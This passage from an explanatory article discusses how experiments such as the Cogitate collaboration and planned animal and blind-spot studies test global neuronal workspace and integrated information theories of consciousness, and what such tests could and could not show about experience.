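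Both theories could survive even if all these predictions were wrong, because the experiment tested additional claims about where in the brain the broadcasting or integration happens. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* describes all three pairs of predictions as quite peripheral for this reason. If IIT's supporters found that the front of the cortex had the right kind of wiring, they could revise their claim about where consciousness is located and keep the theory. Delbrück couldn't have saved his scheme for copying DNA so easily, because the patchwork of old and new pieces was essential to it.

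### Tests in animals and other new experiments

The Cogitate researchers recorded the brain without changing its activity. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in monkeys and mice. The researchers plan to record from individual neurons while the animals see pictures or hear sounds. On some trials, they will also disturb the prefrontal cortex, using electric current in the monkeys and light that silences neurons in the mice. The light technique is close to the kind of tool Crick asked for in 1979.

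GNWT predicts that disturbing the prefrontal cortex will change how much information about the picture or sound researchers can find in the parietal cortex, farther back. IIT predicts that they will still be able to find it in the parietal or sensory areas. The researchers will keep collecting data until one hypothesis fits at least ten times better than the other. They have also revised GNWT's prediction about timing. In the Cogitate experiment, the prediction was that the workspace would hold a picture silently between two bursts of activity. Now the prediction is that the workspace will hold it through sustained activity, and the researchers are only weakly committed to predicting a second burst.

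The new experiment could show that one part of the brain affects another, which recordings alone can't show. But it will measure information in neurons, not experience. Gibbons and colleagues assume that the animals are conscious of the pictures and sounds, and cite earlier evidence for this. If a mouse's visual cortex still carries information about a picture while its prefrontal cortex is silent, the mouse may still see the picture, or it may process the picture without consciously seeing it, as in blindsight.

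Sorting through all the theories this way would take a very long time. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that there are more than two dozen and that each collaboration takes years, costs a lot and covers only a few of them. Even 24 theories would make 276 pairs, but scientists don't need to compare every pair if one result counts against several theories at once. For example, the missing prefrontal information about which way a face was pointing is also a problem for some higher-order theories. However, *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that if several theories predict the same measurement, an experiment can challenge all of them without telling them apart.

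### What a successful test would show

If every prediction of GNWT had come true, researchers would have had good evidence that when people see something, information about it spreads through the brain as the theory describes. That would help explain how people can name what they see, remember it and act on it. Chalmers and Dennett disagree about whether it would also explain why people experience what they see, and neither would have had to change his mind.

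Meselson and Stahl only had to test whether cells used template copying, because it was already clear that such copying would reproduce the DNA sequence. By contrast, even people who accept that the brain broadcasts information can doubt that broadcasting would produce experience.

In *Naturalizing perceptual experience*, Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll (2026) imagine people who can see the baskets of hot air balloons but not the balloons. These people discover that the air just above a basket is warm whenever the basket flies. Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll say this discovery would hardly help explain how baskets fly. That seems too pessimistic, because anyone who also knew that warm air rises would have an excellent clue. Consciousness researchers have found correlates of experience, but they know of no principle that connects these to experience the way the rising of warm air connects heat to flight.

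One planned experiment starts from a proposed principle of this kind. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, and the brain's connections for that part of the visual field differ from those around it. IIT's supporters claim that the way space feels depends on how neurons are connected, even when those neurons are inactive. They therefore predict that people experience space as distorted there, and *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test. If people experience the distortion that the theory predicts, researchers will have worked out a feature of experience from the arrangement of the brain's parts. Even Chalmers allows that physical facts might explain how experiences are structured, so he could accept the result and still ask why space feels like anything.
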